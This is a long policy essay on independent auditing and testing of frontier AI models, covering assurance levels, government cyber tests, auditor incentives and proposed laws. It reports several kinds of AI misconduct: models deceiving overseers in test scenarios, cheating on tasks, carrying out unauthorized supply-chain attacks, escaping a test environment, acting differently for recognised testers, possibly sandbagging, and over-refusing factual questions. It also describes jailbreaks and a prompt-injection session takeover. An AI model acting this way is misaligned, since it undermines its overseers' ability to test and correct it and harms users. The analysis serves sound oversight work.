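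In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and reported that two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Claude or better on most of Anthropic's alignment tests. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

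A rival has skills and computing power that most outsiders lack, and no wish to flatter the developer. It does have a commercial reason to emphasise faults, though both companies also reported results that favoured the other. Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because a developer would hesitate to show a competitor an unreleased model. All six models tested were already on sale. Rivals can also fall out. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over commercial terms, although it said it would still allow safety testing.

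### From ordinary use to company records

A tester with an ordinary account can send Alder-1 requests and read the answers. One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but failed attempts are only weak evidence that they work. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A hundred failures therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and attackers can try thousands of times. Alder may also notice the unusual requests and close the account.

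Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Such material seldom gives the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, and it cannot show whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

Early access to a version without safeguards lets testers measure capability directly. Some developers also provide the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, which may include a comment that the task looks like a test. If testers suspect that the model is performing below its ability and the developer lets them fine-tune it, further training on similar tasks may bring out the hidden ability.

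A tester with access to the parameters can record the model's internal activity while it runs. If a certain pattern appears whenever Alder-1 detects a test, the tester can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. However, the tester may mistake an unrelated pattern for the one that matters. Alder would probably insist that the work take place on its own servers, because it could not recall a stolen copy of the parameters.

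Auditors can learn other things from company records, such as how many tests Alder ran and left out, or who overruled a worried engineer. Reading the records is slow without help from the people who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

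### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe any of this work, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels describe how much an auditor relies on the company's honesty.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader may conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the stated properties, if the company was honest | Yes, the best existing practice |
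| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its main risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same, with much less room for error or concealment | No |
| AAL-4 | Checks even against a company that is trying to deceive | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

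Suppose Alder claims that Alder-1 cannot break into the practice network. An AAL-1 auditor tests the version that Alder supplies and trusts that customers will get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor also interviews the engineers and reads the launch decision. An AAL-4 auditor has to rule out that Alder keeps a stronger model in an undisclosed data centre, which requires an account of all of Alder's computing. Nobody yet knows how to obtain that account without exposing the company's secrets.

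Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the leading edge. Several of them work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so there is reason for caution about their claim that the need is urgent. There is less reason for caution about their finding that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach, because it limits what their organisations can sell.

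An assurance level measures how deep the check went, not whether the company passed. A deep check also doesn't help if it covers the wrong risks. Government tests concentrate on misuse by attackers, whereas Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover theft of the model, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as addiction. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently defined them too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much.

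California has begun to define who counts as an auditor. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that the governor's office calls them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. A customer of a registered auditor would still want to know the assurance level of the particular audit.

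### Faults that outsiders have found

Government testers have helped fix faults both before and after release. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards and the internal rules behind them, and AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its systems and policies in response.

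CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless. CAISI showed that an attacker who combined the flaws with a hidden instruction to the model could take over the user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found these flaws afterwards, so this case supports continued testing at least as much as testing before release.

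The British and American teams also found a jailbreak for the filters on Anthropic's Claude models. It was general enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the filter system instead of patching it.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company, because it deceived its overseers so readily in Apollo's scenarios. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a training fault that made the model too obedient to harmful instructions, trained it further, and released a later version. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card, but it alone decided whether the further training had fixed the problem well enough for release.

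These cases show that testers without legal power can still get faults fixed. But the sample is biased, because most of the accounts come from developers, who are more willing to describe faults they fixed than ones they didn't.

### The UK institute's hardest network

In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Earlier practice networks did have one, so success on them showed only that a model could find a weakness someone had left there.

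Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The three OpenAI models that AISI tested did very differently:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
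| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models. They formed and tested ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

Three conditions limit what this result shows. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a customer can get from them. No security team was watching the network. This matters most for estimating the danger to real companies, whose defenders might have noticed an intruder during fifteen hours of activity. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes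 that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate of 78%, but that would hardly change the conclusion.

Irregular, a private testing firm, found a similar jump with different tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Still, Irregular's results show that GPT-6 Astra has limits. Zero Energy could no longer show this once the model had solved it every time.

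AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it, and published the result on 1 December. At launch, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical". AISI's test confirmed this rating and gave outsiders a reason to believe it, but the public didn't see the result until about two weeks after the model's release.

The result also shows that, in outside testing, specialist work can cost far more than running the model. At the median cost, all twelve runs would come to about $2,000, compared with five months of specialist work. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to last much longer. AISI can still use the network to compare other developers' models, and plans to test some, but it needs a harder test to measure OpenAI's next model.

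AISI studies how models behave as well as what they can do. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, an intruder tampers with software that others will install. A score for hacking ability would not have shown that the model sometimes did this without permission.

### Models that respond to who is asking

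All these results rely on the assumption that a model treats a tester much as it treats anyone else. Transluce tested that assumption in August 2026. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes the work in detail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text that the model reads. The researchers varied that address and a short note giving the user's name and work, and kept the tasks the same.

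The experiment used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude answered 100 items on each of four tasks. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving a hard question, marked an answer out of ten, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

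The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence in its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower. Its marks were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused requests equally often with both groups.

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the share of borderline requests it treated as suspicious fell by 7.3 percentage points. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

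Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. The first results had made Askell an obvious choice, but she did not have the largest effect on every model. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, she ranked 45th of all 280 identities, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first.

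A tester who reads the model's reasoning may not notice any of this. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials. In the wider comparison, some older models mentioned it more often, including Claude Opus 4.5, in 30% of trials. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%.

None of this shows that models deceive testers. A model's stated confidence may differ from its conduct, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tried. But invented people with AI employers affected Claude in the same direction as famous people did, though less strongly, so even an unknown tester with an institute's email address might get slightly unusual answers. Conversely, tests that use made-up names and companies can miss behaviour that appears only with real and important people.

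One remedy is to repeat part of each test under an ordinary identity and compare the results. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model helps, the number of independent trials needed under each identity is roughly:

**n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²**

Here p is the usual rate of the outcome, and δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to have an 80% chance of detecting. If the model helps 20% of the time, detecting a difference of 7 percentage points takes about 520 trials for each identity, and detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 11,400. Testers can afford that many trials with short questions, but nobody will pay for them on Zero Energy, where each run costs $168.

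Chiodo would instead sample the work a model does when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of ordinary use can show whether a test result was representative, but few customers will have made the rare, dangerous requests that testers care about most.

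### Few people and little time

Krywko reports that it is difficult to find enough qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can judge that part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people worldwide did this work full-time and a thorough audit took 20 of them. Auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord at once would take 120 people, or 40% of the total, and many of the remaining 180 would lack the right specialism. Developers also compete for the same people.

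Testers are equally short of time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025 and used only simple scaffolds. It still noticed that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of task attempts, but warned that better preparation might have revealed greater capabilities.

A short test can also end before a model reaches its best performance. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its two practice networks. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The model failed on one network, Cooling Tower, but a newer version that AISI received later completed both. Anyone who read only the first result would have underestimated the model Anthropic was developing.

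Giving outsiders access to a model creates security risks. A connection to a version without safeguards is a valuable target for thieves, and a model under test may also escape the tester's environment, as happened with Anthropic's evaluation partner. In October 2026 AISI published an account of recent security improvements to its test environment and the work that remained. A small non-profit would find such improvements harder to afford. Developers can therefore credibly cite security as a reason to refuse deeper access, and outsiders have trouble telling when it is an excuse.

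Almost all of this work depends on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues write that access usually rests on individual contracts whose terms seldom become public, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish. A tester that embarrasses Alder may not get access to Alder-2 in time to test it before release, and the tester can worry about this even if Alder makes no threat. It is hard to say how often such worries change a report, because outsiders cannot tell when a finding has been softened.

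### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Amodei wanted the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the evaluators would check whether companies were doing so. Testing a finished model cannot establish this, because the company may already be training a stronger one.

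Chiodo told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". He expects evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to befriend the people they assess and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The objection is hard to reconcile with Chiodo's other demand, that auditors get access to people above all. Staff are more likely to mention a problem to someone they see every day than to a stranger with a list of questions. An evaluator who doesn't work in the office can still have the right to interview anyone, but will hear about fewer problems.

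Older industries offer evidence for and against placing inspectors inside companies. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors, many of whom worked inside the banks they oversaw, had become too deferential to those banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless keeps resident inspectors at every working nuclear power plant, though it employs them itself and moves them after at most seven years. Neither case includes a comparison with similar companies that had no resident inspectors, so the two cases show that capture is a danger, but not that it outweighs the benefit of what inspectors learn.

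The right to publish findings is also in dispute. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

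Some redaction is unavoidable because a full account of how to defeat Alder's filters would help attackers. But a finding can be both sensitive and embarrassing. If the evaluators write that the filters miss a third of dangerous requests in long documents, Alder can honestly call that security-sensitive and remove it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public reads a shortened version. This protects against a misleading summary only if a regulator compares the two versions and can object.

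Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, in California on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers instead of letting the companies choose their own. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

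The bill also changes who counts as a large frontier developer. Developers would qualify by spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, rather than by their revenue. Fern, the start-up with few customers and a model that cost $150 million in computing to train, would almost certainly qualify. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the compute threshold would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the EU's figure.

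State assignment removes one source of pressure on evaluators, because Alder could not replace one it disliked. It does not prevent friendships at work, so California would also need rotation or something similar. Evaluators would still be in short supply, and the state would have to compete with Alder to hire them.

Unlike existing outside testers, the evaluators would work alongside an agency with the power to intervene. The bill lets California's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that officials could stop a model's training in an emergency. A worrying test score without an incident might not justify such an order, so the power is narrower than a right to approve each release.

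Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, strongly endorses AB 1 but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in the text. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support it in a personal capacity. A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing that developers may use for AI research. Officials would struggle to enforce that limit without someone inside the companies who can see what the computers are doing.

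Both bills are only proposals, and Congress may override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced that draft either.

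## Who chooses and pays the outside tester

An outside tester may still depend on the developer it tests. Suppose a developer, Alder, picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides each year whether to renew the contract. Even if the auditor shares no staff or owners with Alder and nobody offers a bribe, it has a reason to be lenient, because Alder can respond to a harsh report by hiring a rival known for milder ones. Other developers may do the same.

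Leniency pays for the auditor if:

**g · V > q · S**

V is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, and g is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client. As before, q is the probability that someone finds out the auditor was lenient, and S is what the auditor would then lose in fines, other clients or its licence. If V is $10 million and a harsh report raises the chance of losing Alder by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If exposure would cost it $20 million, leniency is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 15%.

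Defenders of the usual arrangement say that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. An auditor with a hundred clients should therefore care more about its reputation than about keeping any one client. This assumes that lenient auditors have a reasonable chance of being caught, and that they know when they are being lenient. Some psychologists doubt the second assumption because they think people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

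### A field experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on the problem comes from factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state, and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees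 ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts and left the other 240 under the old rules:

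1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

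The first two parts brought g in the formula close to zero, the third raised q, and the fourth gave auditors something to lose if their readings were wrong.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants audited under the old rules, and the auditors did not expect these visits. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. For most of the plants, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

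| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust: engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new rules were thus about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They still misreported some readings, recording far more dust levels just below the limit than the engineers found. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

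Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

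Honest audits reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was likely to act on them, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions over readings just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

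### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The researchers tested the four parts as one package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Their one clue about the bonus is that when it began, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This suggests that the bonus improved honesty, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

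The four parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but faced no repeat checks could take the higher fee and still write a false report. If repeat checks were the only change and plants still chose their own auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A lawmaker who adopts only one part therefore can't count on a quarter of the benefit, and may get none.

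Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show who should fund such a pool or whether companies would agree to pay into it.

Smoke is much easier to measure than AI risk. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer with the same equipment could sample the same chimney ten days later. AI testers seldom have a fixed limit or a system that stays the same during testing. Scores depend on the scaffold, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation. If a second tester gets a different score for Alder-1, the first may have been careless, or the two may have tested slightly different things.

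Paying testers for accuracy could work only for tasks with checkable answers, such as rerunning a fixed set of questions or confirming that Alder ran the tests it had promised. It would not suit judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that question has no agreed right answer. A bonus for matching a second tester's findings might even discourage testers from looking for dangers that nobody else has thought of.

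An AI developer can reward leniency with access as well as pay. The auditors in Gujarat needed little from the plant beyond entry and a place to take samples, but AI testers would still depend on Alder for access even if a central pool paid them. An AI version of the experiment would therefore need a fifth part, a legal right of access.

### Enron, credit ratings and Wirecard

Financial auditors are far larger than the firms in Gujarat and have more valuable reputations. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships outside its main accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen had approved the accounts, even though it had tens of thousands of employees and clients around the world and so had an enormous S. One case does not show that reputation never works, because auditors who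 stay honest to protect their reputations don't make the news.

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and the largest agencies charge the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest rating to huge amounts of debt backed by risky mortgages. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The original ratings may have reflected an honest mistake about house prices, which many people with no fees at stake also made.

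Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite separate bias from error better. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the staff who monitored old ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented staff who rated them. The gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades.

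Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank to confirm money that Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and a determined company can deceive an honest auditor. But a second firm, KPMG, helped expose the problem. Wirecard had hired it for a special audit after press allegations, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's business.

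Lawmakers responded to these scandals mainly by making auditors' failures more likely to be exposed and the consequences more severe. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine them. After Wirecard, Germany raised auditors' liability and tightened its ten-year limit on keeping the same audit firm.

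Proposals to take the choice away from the client did worse. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out of Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never adopted the plan. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

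The weaker reforms have not made audits reliable. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

### How current AI rules compare

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor for its yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest and its methods. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can restrict copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.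 DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes provisions on independence and access.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, within the reasons the law allows, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for state officials to see the full version. An auditor could partly make up for this by commenting publicly on the redactions, as METR once did after comparing a developer's redacted safety document with the original. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives Alder another reason to prefer an auditor who describes problems gently.

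Under these rules, Alder can't pay extra for a good report, but it can still hire someone else after a bad one. A single three-year contract that Alder could neither end early nor renew would reduce the pressure on the tester to be lenient. Gujarat's experience suggests this would not be enough. Auditors there were lenient despite a three-year limit because they still wanted other plants to hire them.

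The White House accord has fewer conditions but starts a year earlier. It set no dates when the six companies signed it in September 2026, but Stan reports that they agreed on several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

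The auditors will therefore begin up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a date faces no set penalty. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord did get six of the largest AI companies to promise audits while Congress had passed nothing. Letting the independent board committee hire the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for financial audits, would improve the accord at little cost.

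Three measures in California and Virginia address AI auditors, but none requires a developer to have an audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 bans anyone who is not on the state's new register of AI auditors from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

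The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, and Brundage and colleagues add that this requirement includes monitoring after release. The developer chooses the evaluator. One of the Code's two exceptions applies to developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. This gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly, since a low fee and two weeks' notice may well attract nobody. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code by January 2026. Separately, the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

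| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Repeat checks | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Central pool, flat fee | Random 20% of readings | Bonus in second year |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | None in the audit rule | None in the audit rule |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | None announced | None announced |
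| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit duty; auditors must register | Not settled | Standards still to come | Standards still to come |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Study only | Study only | Study only |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with two exceptions | Developer | Commission may test, but no fixed share | None |

The Illinois ban on payment by result is the American rule closest to any of the four parts, and the Commission's power to test is the closest in Europe. No rule in force assigns auditors. California's proposed ASSURE Act would assign evaluators inside the largest developers. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license auditors, according to DLA Piper, but developers would still hire them.

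### Other ways to pay and choose

AI testing organisations now get most of their money from philanthropy and the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including an industry levy, payment by insurers and a pool run by a regulator.

The choice matters a good deal to small developers. Suppose an honest audit costs $500,000 whatever the developer's size. If each developer pays for its own, the audit takes 2.5% of Elm's $20 million budget and 0.01% of Alder's $5 billion. If the two companies instead split the $1 million total through a levy proportional to their budgets, Elm pays only about $4,000. A levy is therefore the least expensive option for small developers covered by the law.

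A levy changes who pays the auditor, but not necessarily who chooses it. If Alder can still select its auditor and send the bill to the fund, auditors still have a financial reason to be lenient. Large developers might also control the fund if an industry body managed it, since they would supply nearly all of the money. A government office or an independent board would be a safer manager, and the levy rate would need to stay steady so that companies could not threaten to cut the budget after an embarrassing report.

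Insurers have a direct interest in accurate findings, because they pay if an insured model causes harm. Insurance companies have inspected steam boilers for this reason since the nineteenth century. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning the natural parties to employ them. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. The reasoning is still sound for losses that an insurer would have to pay.

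It is weaker for catastrophes because every policy has a limit. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster and a test would halve that chance, the test is worth up to $5 million to society by the earlier formula. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would spend no more than $250,000 on it. Insurers also have few past AI losses to base premiums on, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Elm might get a cheap policy because it has few customers, or insurers might refuse to cover a company without a record. If the law required insurance, a refusal would keep Elm out of the market.

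Having a regulator assign the auditor comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would also help Elm when auditors are scarce and might prefer richer clients, because an assigned auditor could not turn Elm away or raise the price. But the fixed fee might be higher than what Elm would pay if it chose its own auditor. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, because taking real measurements costs more than inventing them. If Elm could otherwise buy a superficial audit for $270,000, a fixed fee of $500,000 would nearly double its bill, unless a levy covered the difference.

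AI has so few qualified auditors that a random draw could assign a biologist to test a model's hacking ability. The regulator would have to draw from a short list for each subject, and developers would soon know everyone on it. Auditors also need time to learn how a company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields. If auditors get work regardless of how good they are, only repeat checks will catch the lazy ones. One proposal that CDT (the Center for Democracy and Technology) describes is a single testing body. This would stop developers from shopping for auditors, but a flaw in the body's methods would affect every model.

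The remaining option is to let developers choose their auditors and have an outside body inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the example at the start of this section, leniency was no longer profitable once the chance of exposure passed 15%. If an inspector fully repeated a random 20% of audits and always recognised a lenient one, the chance of exposure would be 20%, which is enough to make leniency unprofitable. If the inspector only read the auditors' files for that 20% and missed half of the lenient reports, the chance would be 10%, and leniency would still be profitable. PCAOB inspectors mostly review files, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again.

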